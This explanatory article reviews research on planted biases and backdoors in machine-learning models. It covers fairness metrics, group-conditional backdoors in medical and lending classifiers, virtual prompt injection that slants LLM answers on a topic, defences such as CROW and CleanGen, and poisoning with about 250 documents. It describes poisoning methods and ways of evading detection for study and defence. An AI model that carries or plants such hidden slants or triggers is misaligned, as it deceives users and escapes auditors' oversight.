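# Deliberately planted biases and backdoors in trained models: uses, detection and fairness

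## What a planted bias is and how it is measured

A planted bias is a systematic preference that someone deliberately puts into a machine-learning model. It can concern people, as when a credit model marks down applicants from one group, or subjects and answers, as when a chatbot praises one company's products or never gives a certain name. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The model's builder, an employee, a data supplier or an outside attacker may plant either one, for harmful, commercial, political or corrective purposes. Most research on how such behaviour gets into a model comes from computer security, while the methods for measuring its effect on groups come from the study of algorithmic fairness.

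### Basic terms

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, called its training data. A lender's training data might consist of past loans, each with the borrower's income, debts and job history and a label that records whether the borrower repaid. The model is essentially a long formula with adjustable numbers. During training, software feeds the examples through the formula, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, the formula is arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by numbers called weights, adds some constants and applies a simple non-linear function. Engineers call those constants "biases", a mathematical usage unrelated to slanted judgement, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point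 out in the glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A classifier is a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "approve" and "refuse". It usually computes a probability for each category and outputs the most likely one. A language model learns from large amounts of text and produces text. Few organisations train a large model from scratch. They take an existing one and continue training it on a smaller, specialised set of examples, which is called fine-tuning, and anything someone planted in the original may remain. A deployed chatbot also has a system prompt. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines this as instructions that the developer or application designer supplies to the model, typically ahead of other input. A system prompt changes what the chatbot writes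 without changing the model's weights.

### Bias by accident and bias by design

Most bias in models is unintended. If loan officers spent years refusing creditworthy people from one district, a model trained on their decisions will repeat the pattern. Models also learn shortcuts that have nothing to do with people. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which describes a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. They call such weaknesses "natural trojans" because an attacker can exploit them much as if someone had planted them.

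*Backdoor for Debias* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models rely on a planted bias as heavily as on one already in the data. It used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as "wearing lipstick", to set up 67 yes-or-no tasks in which the person's sex or age was correlated with the right answer. For each task, the researchers stamped two kinds of coloured mark on the photographs. The marks were as strongly correlated with the answer as sex or age was, but were independent of the person's actual sex or age. Models trained on these photographs relied on the marks about as heavily as on the real attribute. In a separate test, the researchers varied how often a mark came with a changed label, and the mark's effect on the output grew gradually as that share rose.

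A planted bias can have any strength, and one that enters through the data works the same way as an accidental one, because in both cases the model exploits a correlation. The experiment covers image classifiers and simple marks, not biases written directly into a model's structure. In the cases it covers, the size of a bias is poor evidence of who caused it. To tell accident from design, an investigator needs to know what people did to the data or the model, and why.

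### Constant or triggered, disclosed or hidden

A constant bias affects every input of the relevant kind. *Poisoning attacks*, lecture notes by Severi and Oprea (2021), describes one way to produce it, the subpopulation attack. Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns a behaviour its users did not ask for. In this attack, the poisoned examples worsen the classifier's results for one part of the population and barely affect the rest. The bias appears without any special mark in the input, so an auditor can find it by comparing results across groups on ordinary cases, provided they think to compare the right groups.

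The same comparison may not reveal a triggered bias on clean inputs, meaning inputs without the trigger. According to the documentation of TrojAI, the programme that Reese and colleagues describe, a useful trigger must be rare in normal operation so that routine tests do not set it off. The attacker should also be able to introduce it at will or foresee when it will occur naturally. A trigger can be a mark in an image, a phrase or a whole topic. *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) introduced the group-conditional backdoor, in which the trigger worsens results for one group but not for others. The distinction between constant and triggered biases is less clear when the trigger is common. For example, a slant that appears whenever a user mentions a certain political party fits the definition of a backdoor, but ordinary use will set it off every day.

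The security literature tends to define its terms to include secrecy and malice. Vassilev and colleagues define a trojan, their near-synonym for a backdoor, as a malicious modification that is difficult to detect, and Bengio and colleagues define tampering as secret interference with a system's development. "Planted bias" also covers preferences that their makers announce. For example, a bank plants a bias openly when it publishes a lower approval threshold for a disadvantaged group, which is a form of positive discrimination. Wu and colleagues also planted a bias openly, releasing the code for one that offsets a bias the model had learned from its data.

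Auditors can test whether the effect of a disclosed preference has the declared direction and size, but they have to search for a hidden preference without knowing what to look for. Disclosure does not settle whether a preference is acceptable, because a disclosed preference can be unlawful and a hidden one can be as harmless as an ownership mark.

### Where a planted bias can sit

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) sorts backdoors by whether someone altered the training data, the weights or the network's structure. Reese and colleagues use the same division. Vassilev and colleagues also count the software around the model as part of an AI system, and for planted bias that software matters as much as the data, weights and structure.

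- **The data.** Before training begins, someone relabels part of one group's repaid loans as defaults. The engineers who then train the model can be entirely honest and still produce a biased one.
- **The weights.** Someone with access to the finished model file edits its numbers or fine-tunes it towards a new preference. Reese and colleagues describe an early demonstration, *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, in which the attackers did not have the original training data. They built a synthetic substitute from the model itself and retrained the model on that.
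- **The computation graph.** This is the map of operations that an input passes through on its way to an output. An extra branch in the map can check for a mark on a loan application and, if it finds one, override the result. Such a branch is a logical backdoor: an if-then condition that someone wrote directly into the model.
- **The surrounding software.** A system prompt tells a bank's chatbot to recommend the bank's own loans, or a filter deletes a certain name from every answer. The model file is clean, and an inspection of its weights will find nothing.

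Where a bias is planted in a model determines who could have planted it and what will remove it. Childress and colleagues report an experiment by Langford and colleagues, who reset every weight in a network with a planted branch and retrained it on clean images. The branch still produced the attacker's result in 96.2% of triggered cases, because it was part of the network's architecture and retraining changed only the weights. The same treatment reduced the success rate of a conventional backdoor in the weights to below 2%.

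### Early history

Before neural network backdoors existed, attackers had already tampered with the training data of statistical spam filters, feeding them misleading examples so that they would block legitimate mail. The history of backdoors in neural networks begins in August 2017 with *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network, or downloads a finished one, and checks only its accuracy on held-back test images. They asked whether a dishonest trainer could pass that check and still control the network.

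Their main case was a classifier for US traffic signs. They poisoned its training data so that it would read a stop sign with a small sticker as a speed limit sign. When the sticker was a yellow square, the classifier averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for an unpoisoned network, and misread about 90% of the stickered stop signs. It also misread a photograph of a real stop sign near the researchers' office with a yellow note stuck on it. They then retrained the network's final layers to recognise Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than an unpoisoned equivalent, and 61.6% when the sticker was present.

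These were small image classifiers, and the attacker ran the whole training process, which Severi and Oprea call a very strong assumption. They also thought the backdoor would probably not survive if all the layers were fine-tuned, whereas the Swedish experiment had left the earlier layers unchanged. The lasting result is that good accuracy on clean inputs, which the customer checks, is no evidence that a network has no backdoor.

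Before 2020, poisoning research mostly aimed to make models less accurate. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) instead aimed to create or deepen a disadvantage for a particular group. It mentioned that the developer of a tool for predicting reoffending might select its training data in a discriminatory way. Later that year, *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) combined both aims in one mathematical objective, with an adjustable factor that sets how much the attack concentrates on fairness. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (Van, Du and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to models trained under explicit fairness requirements.

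Early attacks were easy to notice. Xue and colleagues note that they often reduced accuracy by more than 10%, and that standard fairness tests readily exposed them because the bias appeared on ordinary test data. More recently, Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, produced larger disparities than earlier methods on several types of model, with a similar or slightly greater loss of accuracy. Their attack is still a constant bias, though, and they describe it as stealthy only where nobody monitors fairness for the affected group.

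### Measuring the effect on groups

Three rates describe how a yes-or-no model treats a group. For a lender they are:

- the selection rate, the share of the group's applicants whom the model approves;
- the true positive rate (TPR), the share approved among those who would repay;
- the true negative rate (TNR), the share refused among those who would not repay.

Equalized odds, a criterion that *FairBalance* (2021) credits to Hardt and colleagues, requires the true positive rate and the true negative rate each to be the same in both groups. Real models rarely meet it exactly, so researchers measure the shortfall. The equalized odds gap, in the form that Wu and colleagues use, is

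½(|TPR_A − TPR_B| + |TNR_A − TNR_B|)

where A and B are the two groups. It runs from 0, when the error rates match, to 1, when the model approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other.

Suppose a lender's model assesses two groups of 500 applicants, and 300 people in each group would repay. In each group, the model approves 270 of the 300 who would repay and 20 of the 200 who would not. The share of repayers approved and the share of non-repayers rejected are then both 0.90 in each group, so the gap between the groups is 0. Now suppose someone plants a bias that makes the model approve only 30 of the 300 repayers and 2 of the 200 non-repayers in group B.

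| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved (of 300) | 270 | 270 | 30 |
| Bad borrowers approved (of 200) | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| True negative rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Selection rate | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.064 |

The new gap is ½(|0.90 − 0.10| + |0.90 − 0.99|) = ½(0.80 + 0.09) = 0.445. The true negative rate in group B rises because a model that refuses nearly everyone in the group also refuses nearly all of its bad borrowers. Overall accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.678, which any lender would notice. But if group B made up a twentieth of applicants, accuracy would fall only to about 0.88, and a lender could mistake the drop for normal monthly variation.

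Selection rates are easier to obtain than the other two, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. But they can mislead when the share who would repay differs between groups. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) gives a group's selection rate as p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR), where p is the share of the group who would repay. If 200 people in group B would repay instead of 300, and the unbiased model kept both rates at 0.90, it would select 0.42 of group B and 0.58 of group A, a difference of 16 percentage points with an equalized odds gap of 0. Whether that difference is unfair depends on which measure one thinks fairness requires.

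Published figures for the gap are not always comparable. Chan and Tong take the larger of the two differences instead of their average, which would give 0.80 for the biased lender. *FairBalance* describes an average that keeps plus and minus signs, so opposite differences can cancel. In an example from *Fairness Metrics* (2020), two groups have true positive rates of 0.7 and 0.4 and true negative rates of 0.8 and 0.6. The gap is 0.25 by the formula above, 0.3 by Chan and Tong's version and only 0.05 by the signed average. The abbreviation EOD is also ambiguous. Chan and Tong use it for "equalized odds difference", while *FairBalance* uses it for "equal opportunity difference", which compares only true positive rates.

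The measured gap also depends on which inputs are tested. If the lender's planted bias were a backdoor, the same model could have a gap of 0 on clean applications and 0.445 on applications that carry the trigger.

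## Unfair treatment that appears only with a trigger

An ordinary backdoor treats all groups alike. To plant one in a loan classifier, an attacker adds a mark, called the trigger, to some training applications and changes their labels to "refuse", and the model learns that the trigger means refusal. Nothing in those examples connects the trigger with a particular group, so the model refuses applications with the trigger from everyone. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) measured this in *TrojFair* on a classifier that estimates age from photographs of faces. Their ordinary backdoor produced the planted answer for 99.9% of women's photographs with the trigger and 99.7% of men's. Even when they poisoned only photographs of women, the backdoor worked on 98.9% of men's. The trigger alone was presumably enough to predict the planted label, so training did not push the model to use the person's sex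 as well.

A group-conditional backdoor depends on the trigger and the group together. In the lending example, it would change the share of good borrowers approved in only one of four cases:

| | No trigger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Group B | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, express the attacker's objective as a disparity:

|ACC(other group) − ACC(targeted group)|

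Here ACC is accuracy, the share of a group's inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attacker wants the disparity to be near zero on clean inputs and large on triggered ones. On clean applications, the lender's model classifies 90% of each group correctly, so the disparity is 0. On triggered applications, it still classifies 90% of group A correctly. In group B, it correctly classifies only 30 of the 300 good borrowers and 198 of the 200 bad ones, or 45.6% of the group, so the disparity is 0.444.

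That figure is close to the equalized odds gap of 0.445 only by coincidence. Accuracy pools good and bad borrowers, so it can hide serious harm. If only 10% of group B would repay and the trigger made the model refuse the whole group, the model would be correct for 90% of group B, the same as for group A. The disparity would be 0 even though every good borrower in group B was refused a loan, while the equalized odds gap would be 0.5. The main experiments on group-conditional backdoors all report differences in accuracy, so their results share this weakness.

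### Why a routine fairness check misses it

A check before deployment normally uses clean test data, on which the lender's model has no gap at all. Monitoring live decisions helps only a little if the trigger is rare. If 1% of applications carry it, group B's true positive rate is

0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.892

instead of 0.90. Out of 300 good borrowers, the lender approves between 267 and 268 on average, where it would otherwise approve 270. Chance alone typically moves a rate measured on 300 people by about 0.017, twice the size of the fall. The lender would need nearly 12,000 good borrowers in each group before the difference reached two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. The overall approval rate, which is easier to observe, falls only from 0.58 to 0.575.

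The trigger cuts a creditworthy group B applicant's chance of approval from 90% to 10%. Among 100,000 creditworthy applicants in group B, 1,000 would have applications that carry the trigger, and about 800 of those would lose a loan they would otherwise have received.

The measured gap is proportional to the share of applications that carry the trigger. In this example, it is about 0.004 at 1%, 0.045 at 10% and the full 0.445 at 100%. An attacker therefore has to choose between harming many people and staying hidden. An auditor could see the full gap by separating the applications that carry the trigger from the rest, but would first have to know what the trigger is.

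### Early results on images and text

Zheng and colleagues tested group-conditional backdoors on two collections of skin images and one of faces. One of the skin collections, Fitzpatrick17k, has 16,577 clinical photographs labelled by skin type. The researchers targeted patients with dark skin and planted the answer "malignant", so the harm would be false cancer alarms. When the trigger was present, a standard image classifier labelled 93.6% of the dark-skinned group's images malignant, compared with 12.4% of the light-skinned group's. The accuracy gap between the groups was 57.6 percentage points on triggered images and 4.5 points on clean ones. An unpoisoned model had a gap of 5.0 points on clean images, so the poisoned model would have appeared slightly fairer in a test on clean images.

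Across the three collections and two types of model, the triggered gap ranged from 49.6 to 65.7 points, and clean accuracy fell by about one point at most. Depending on the collection and model, between 3.6% and 22.1% of the other group's triggered images also received the planted answer. In the second skin collection, where the researchers targeted patients under 20, even the unpoisoned models had an accuracy gap of about 13 points between age groups, so an auditor could not have taken a gap of that size as a sign of tampering.

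Xue and colleagues extended the attack to text in *BadFair*. Their main case was a classifier that screens online comments for abuse. The attack targeted Jewish people and planted the answer "non-toxic", so abusive comments about them would get through the filter if they carried the trigger. The other two tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, with women as the target, and sorting news by subject, with stories about Asia as the target. On average, the classifiers gave the planted answer for more than 85% of the targeted group's triggered texts, with a range of 78.4% to 95.6%. The triggered gap ranged from 42.8 to 79.3 points.

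The input in these tasks has no field for anyone's group. The model infers the group from the picture or the wording, so deleting group labels from the input offers no protection. In the text experiments, "group" refers to whoever the comment or story is about, not its author.

### How earlier poisoning differs

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the subpopulation attack, which worsens a model's results for one part of the population without any trigger. One test used census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Poisoning the training data cut the model's accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school from 91.4% to 76.7%. Jagielski and colleagues called such attacks extremely stealthy, because they work on unaltered inputs and need relatively few poisoned examples, which resemble the rest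 of the training data. In attacks on the five worst-affected groups tested in the census data, accuracy for people outside the targeted group fell by an average of only 1.4 percentage points.

They also proved that, under certain assumptions, attacking a smaller subgroup takes fewer false examples. Some learning methods in effect decide each subgroup's label from that subgroup's own examples, so false examples can outweigh the real ones. The proof rules out a purely automatic defence for such methods, but not a check by people who have carefully labelled test data.

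In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) relabelled chest X-rays of chosen groups so that a model would miss their pneumonia. The attack reduced performance for each of the sex and age groups they could assess while leaving overall performance almost unchanged. Among age groups, patients under 20 were the most vulnerable. The bias against women or men also appeared when the researchers tested the models on two other X-ray collections. They call the bias undetectable, though they measured it by comparing how often the model missed pneumonia in each group. Someone who looked only at overall performance, or had no record of patients' sex and age, would not detect it.

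Xue and colleagues compared subpopulation poisoning, an ordinary backdoor and their own attack on the same comment classifier:

| Planted behaviour | Accuracy on clean comments | Gap on clean comments | Gap on triggered comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 2.7 points | – |
| Subpopulation poisoning | 71.2% | 75.8 points | – |
| Ordinary backdoor | 88.7% | 3.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Group-conditional backdoor | 88.4% | 3.2 points | 45.5 points |

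The usual fairness test would expose the subpopulation attack immediately. The comparison probably makes such attacks seem easier to notice than they are, because Jagielski and colleagues carried out theirs with much less damage to overall accuracy. An auditor would find even a large gap only by testing the right group, and most audits don't examine categories as narrow as "Black women whose education ended with high school".

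Conventional backdoor detectors also did poorly against the group-conditional version. Two methods that try to reconstruct the trigger distinguished poisoned comment classifiers from clean ones with 54% and 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. On ordinary backdoors they scored at least 94%.

### Whether the bias survives further training

Zheng, Xue and their colleagues tested models right after poisoned training. In practice, a hospital might download a model and fine-tune it several times on its own data, which can erase a backdoor. Luo and Shu tested whether a group-conditional backdoor would persist through such fine-tuning in models that answer questions about images. Their main test used LLaVA, an openly available model with 7 billion weights, and the HAM10000 collection of skin images. The backdoor targeted women, and the planted answer was melanoma, a serious skin cancer.

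Further training on clean images removed most of the effect of two earlier backdoors, *TrojFair* and *BadFair*, but did not reliably remove the new one. After two rounds of this training, the model with the new backdoor answered correctly for 61–65% of women's triggered images and 92–94% of men's, a disparity of 27.6 to 33.0 points depending on the training method. On clean images, its accuracy was above 95% and the disparity was at most 1.5 points. The researchers also adapted the earlier attacks to the same model. Those attacks began with larger disparities, 64.3 points for *TrojFair* and 55.7 for *BadFair*, which fell to about 10 points or less after the two rounds.

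The result is less uniform than the headline figure suggests:

- Before any further training, the new backdoor's disparity on clean skin images was 8.4 points and clean accuracy was only 79%. A buyer who tested the downloaded model straight away would have had some reason for concern, though not proof of a backdoor.
- On chest X-rays, the final triggered disparity was only 14–15 points, and the model was right about just 56% of clean images.
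- With two other models, the final disparity on skin images was about 15–17 points and about 70 points.
- When the researchers moved the attack to skin images from a different patient population, the final disparity was below 10 points for both models they tested.
- A simple patch in the image, the sort of mark that someone could add by hand, left a disparity of only 9.5 points. The strong results required small changes across the whole image file and extra text in the question.

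All of these tests limited answers to fixed categories. Luo and Shu did not examine free-form answers, such as a written diagnosis or a letter explaining a refusal.

### Who could plant it and who could trigger it

Several kinds of supplier could deliver such a model. Zheng's and Xue's teams each assumed an attacker who can alter part of the training data but not the model. Xue and colleagues used a collection of 2 million public comments that any company can download to build a filter. In medicine, Kulkarni and colleagues point to automatic labelling tools and tampering with finished datasets as possible routes. Luo and Shu assumed a model provider who fully controls training before release. The provider then has no access to the customer's data but can guess what kind of work the model will do. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*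 describes a related attack, not aimed at any group, that also needed only a general idea of the customer's task. When the attacker guessed badly, the customised model was nearly useless at its real job, which the customer would notice.

Unfair treatment can also come from a participant in shared training. In federated learning, several organisations train copies of a model on their own data and combine the updates, so that none has to hand over its records. *Unfair Trojan* (Furth, Khreishah and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker in such a scheme could raise the difference in selection rates between groups by up to 30% without a significant loss of accuracy. Zheng and colleagues objected that an earlier version of this attack assumed the attacker could replace the shared model, and that its effect on image recognition was limited. *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated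 Learning* (2025), whose tests included credit and banking data, reports that malicious participants increased bias by up to 90%, though this bias is constant and needs no trigger.

Recent security research supports the claim that backdoors can reach users through datasets and models supplied by others, but not that they have been used this way against particular groups. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and saved models can compromise AI agents that write code. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that small changes to a finished model can implant a backdoor without retraining. Scanning a downloaded file for malware is not enough, because a backdoor in the weights is conditional behaviour the model has learned, not malicious code (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language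 models at scale*, 2026).

Getting the trigger into real inputs is harder. In most backdoor scenarios the attacker presents the marked input, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. In the lending and medical cases the input belongs to the victim, who has no reason to add a mark that causes a refusal or a false diagnosis. Someone else would have to add it, such as a broker who submits applications, a clinic employee, or whoever maintains the software that prepares the images. That person would not need to know anyone's group, because they could mark every file from one office and the model would harm only the targeted group. Comment filtering is the most plausible of the cases the researchers tested, because the person who writes the abusive comment can also add the trigger.

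*FIDA* (2026), a study of attacks on face-analysis models, warns that some people might set off a backdoor unintentionally, because glasses, facial hair or lip colour can resemble a trigger. It did not measure how often this happens. If such features were common in the targeted group, ordinary monitoring would be more likely to catch the backdoor.

None of these studies reports a group-conditional backdoor in a deployed system. The nearest example is PoisonGPT, a model that states falsehoods. Its makers uploaded it to a public model-sharing site, where it looked just like the genuine model. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article by the security company AISLE, cites it as evidence that the threat has already occurred "in the wild", but PoisonGPT was a demonstration and did not target a group. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because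 such a backdoor passes the ordinary checks that might otherwise reveal it.

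## Training a language model to slant its answers on a topic

A backdoor that harms a loan applicant or a patient works only if someone puts the trigger into the input. This is easier with a language model, because the trigger can be the subject of the question. If someone trains a chatbot to criticise a certain politician, users trigger the criticism by asking about that politician.

### A topic as the trigger

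*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes syntactic triggers, which are particular words, from semantic triggers, which depend on what the input means. A semantic trigger can be a topic, such as a politician, and it works for any phrasing. A question about the politician's health plan and a request for a short biography both set it off, although they may have no unusual word in common. Nobody can list every such input in advance, so the model has to learn from examples which inputs are about the topic.

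A topic trigger affects many more people than a secret phrase does. It is also easier to test for, since an auditor who suspects the right topic can ask the model about it. But it is hard to know which topic to suspect and what an unslanted answer would look like.

### Virtual prompt injection

The best-known method of this kind is virtual prompt injection, which Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. The model learns to answer as if every question on one subject came with an unseen instruction, such as "describe this person negatively". If T is the set of questions on the topic and p is the unseen instruction, the model's response to a question x is:

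- its answer to x and p together, if x belongs to T;
- its ordinary answer to x, if it does not.

The model learns to slant its answers from training examples that pair ordinary questions on the topic with slanted answers, and the input contains no instruction to slant them. Yan and colleagues point out that the attacker could be the developer, who might prefer this method to a written instruction because users sometimes extract system prompts and reviewers can read logs.

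The researchers tested the method on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion weights and 52,000 fine-tuning examples. They replaced 1% of the examples with slanted ones about Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion. They then asked 200 new questions on the topic and used ChatGPT to classify each answer as positive, neutral or negative. The share of negative answers rose from 0% to 44.5% for Biden, from 6% to 72% for OpenAI and from 10% to 32% for abortion. Adding questions on the same topics with ordinary answers had almost no effect, so the slanted answers caused the change. When the researchers instead wrote the instruction openly into each question, only 11% of the original model's answers about Biden were negative, so training was more effective than prompting.

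Much smaller amounts of data also had an effect. With 52 slanted examples, 0.1% of the total, 40% of the answers about Biden were negative. Raising the share above 1% did not increase the effect, probably because some questions are about plain facts or a person's achievements and leave little room for criticism.

The slant reduced the quality of answers about Biden. GPT-4's average rating of them fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of ten, while its rating of answers to general requests hardly changed. An auditor could treat a drop in quality on a single subject as a warning sign. A reader who saw only one answer would have less evidence of the bias, which the researchers found hard to recognise without consulting outside sources.

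The most effective defence tested was having ChatGPT rate every training example and discarding the poor ones. A slanted answer often fits its neutral question badly, so the filter caught most of the planted examples in most settings. It was less successful for abortion and for praise of Biden. Telling the finished Alpaca model to avoid bias had almost no effect on the slant. The same instruction worked better on a version of GPT-3.5 with a planted slant, reducing negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%. The rate for an unpoisoned version was only 0.5%.

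Filtering also works only if the planted behaviour is visible in the training text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught small models secret responses that appeared nowhere in the training data, so that a dataset's owner could detect when a model had been trained on it. Those responses were short random sequences, so the result does not show that someone could plant a political slant this way.

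### When the builder plants the slant

Yan and colleagues mainly considered an outside attacker who contributes a small part of the training data. Das and colleagues assumed that the attacker is the model's builder, who can slant as much of the data as they like. They ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They used the same three topics and slanted 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the fine-tuning data.

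Another model, GPT-5-nano, rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the slant score is that rating divided by 10. The original Llama 2 model scored 0.13 on all three topics. The table gives each method's average score over all topics and proportions of slanted training data. Where there are two figures, one comes from training on the slanted answer alone and the other from training on the slanted answer attached to a normal one.

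| Method | Trigger | Aim: more negative | Aim: more positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Composite backdoor (several trigger words together) | Words | 0.17–0.21 | 0.11–0.12 |
| EmbedX (alters how the model represents trigger words) | Words | 0.21–0.22 | 0.12 |
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.37–0.48 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.13–0.14 |
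| Preference training (rewards the slanted answer over the normal one) | Topic | 0.26–0.29 | 0.15 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers generally work better than word triggers for producing negative slants. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the examples for virtual prompt injection came from GPT-4, a more capable model, while the other methods used Llama 2's own answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on a topic did no better than the word triggers.

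The averages also obscure a jump in the scores for Biden and OpenAI. With ordinary fine-tuning, these scores stayed between 0.11 and 0.17 when up to half of the data was slanted, but rose to about 0.45 and 0.58 when all of it was. A model trained only on slanted answers sees no examples of normal behaviour on other subjects, and the evaluation did not measure whether the slant spread to them. Some of these models may therefore have had a general negative bias rather than a backdoor limited to one topic.

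Most of the models kept their general ability. Das and colleagues measured it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which guessing would score about 0.25. The original model scored 0.46. Virtual prompt injection left the score unchanged, and most other methods lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Only preference training lowered it much more. Some of its negative models scored about 0.2, a drop that any buyer who ran the test would notice.

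No human raters checked the negativity scores, and GPT-5-nano was instructed to rate negativity in general, not the attitude to the topic. An accurate answer about a distressing subject could therefore score higher than a subtly hostile one.

### Whether praise is harder to plant

Training models to give positively slanted answers had little effect. The lowest score in any test of the 7-billion-weight model was 0.10, 0.03 below the original model's, and preference training on positive answers made the model slightly more negative on average. Both research teams suggest that the models were already positive and had little room to become more positive.

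The scale that Das and colleagues used makes this problem worse. Any positive or supportive answer scores 0, so mild approval and flattery get the same score. A score that starts at 0.13 can rise by 0.87 but fall by only 0.13. Virtual prompt injection moved scores 28–40% of the possible distance when the aim was criticism and about 15% when it was praise. This difference is much smaller than the one in the raw scores.

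The earlier Alpaca experiment is a better test because it counted positive answers separately. On abortion, only 35.5% of the original model's answers were positive, so that share could still rise considerably. The last column below shows the rise in each case as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

| Topic and planted attitude | Answers with that attitude before | After | Share of available room used |
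|---|---|---|---|
| Biden, negative | 0% | 44.5% | 45% |
| Biden, positive | 82.5% | 93% | 60% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6% | 72% | 70% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82% | 97% | 83% |
| Abortion, negative | 10% | 32% | 24% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 73% | 58% |

On all three topics, positive answers rose by a larger fraction of the maximum possible increase than negative answers did. On abortion, they also rose more in absolute terms, by 37.5 percentage points compared with 22 for negative answers. These figures support the explanation that positive answers had little room to rise, and count against the idea that praise is always harder to plant.

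Das and colleagues add a second explanation, that positive examples are harder for the model to learn. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. For Llama 2, the positive training answers about Biden had an average perplexity of 7.24, compared with 5.39 for the negative ones, and the positive answers also had higher perplexity on the other two topics. The difficulty may have contributed to the weak results on Llama 2. But it is no reason to think that a company would struggle to train a model to praise it, since 97% of Alpaca's answers about OpenAI were positive after the training.

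### Two ways to remove it

Das and colleagues also tried two existing methods for removing backdoors without knowing the trigger. One, CROW, fine-tunes the suspect model so that its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, change more consistently from layer to layer. It is based on the assumption that these changes are smooth on clean inputs and irregular on triggered ones.

CROW removed most of the weaker slants but largely failed against virtual prompt injection, where the average negative scores were 0.37 and 0.48 before treatment and 0.39 and 0.44 after. The results differed by topic. In the version that attached slanted answers to normal ones, the abortion score fell from about 0.5 to about 0.2, but when all the training data was slanted, the Biden score rose from 0.45 to 0.67. CROW also lowered general ability. Average MMLU scores for the negatively slanted models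 fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. In models with planted praise, CROW sometimes overcorrected and left them more negative than the original.

CleanGen leaves the suspect model unchanged and checks its output as it is generated. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. CleanGen runs a second, trusted model alongside the suspect one. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces it with a token from the trusted model. This lowered the average score of every negative slant to 0.13 or 0.14, with almost no loss of general ability.

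CleanGen requires two models in memory at once, which doubles the computing overhead. The user also needs a trusted second model that is free of the same slant. In these tests it was the original Llama 2, which the researchers had altered to produce the slanted model. That is close to the best possible case, and a user who had the clean original might use it instead. If the trusted model shared the slant, the two sets of probabilities would agree and CleanGen would presumably let the slanted text through.

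### How many documents a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model of any size they tested. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the backdoor made the model write gibberish after a certain phrase. It did not work with 100 documents. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison.

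In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. These experiments tested a backdoor that switched the output from English to German and another, planted during fine-tuning, that made a model comply with harmful requests.

These results don't show that 250 documents could plant a slant on a political topic. The trigger in the main experiment was a specific phrase, and probably only the poisoned documents taught the model what should follow it. A famous politician appears in a huge number of ordinary documents, and a larger training set contains more of them, so the slanted documents would have to compete with all the others. Yan and colleagues similarly suggest that abortion was harder to slant than OpenAI because the model had already been trained on far more text about it.

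Gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than a consistent and believable slant. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more data, and whether a backdoor from this early stage would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened their language-switching backdoor. The 52 examples that slanted Alpaca's answers about Biden are closer to the political case, but they were among only 52,000 examples used in the final fine-tuning.

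### Secret loyalties

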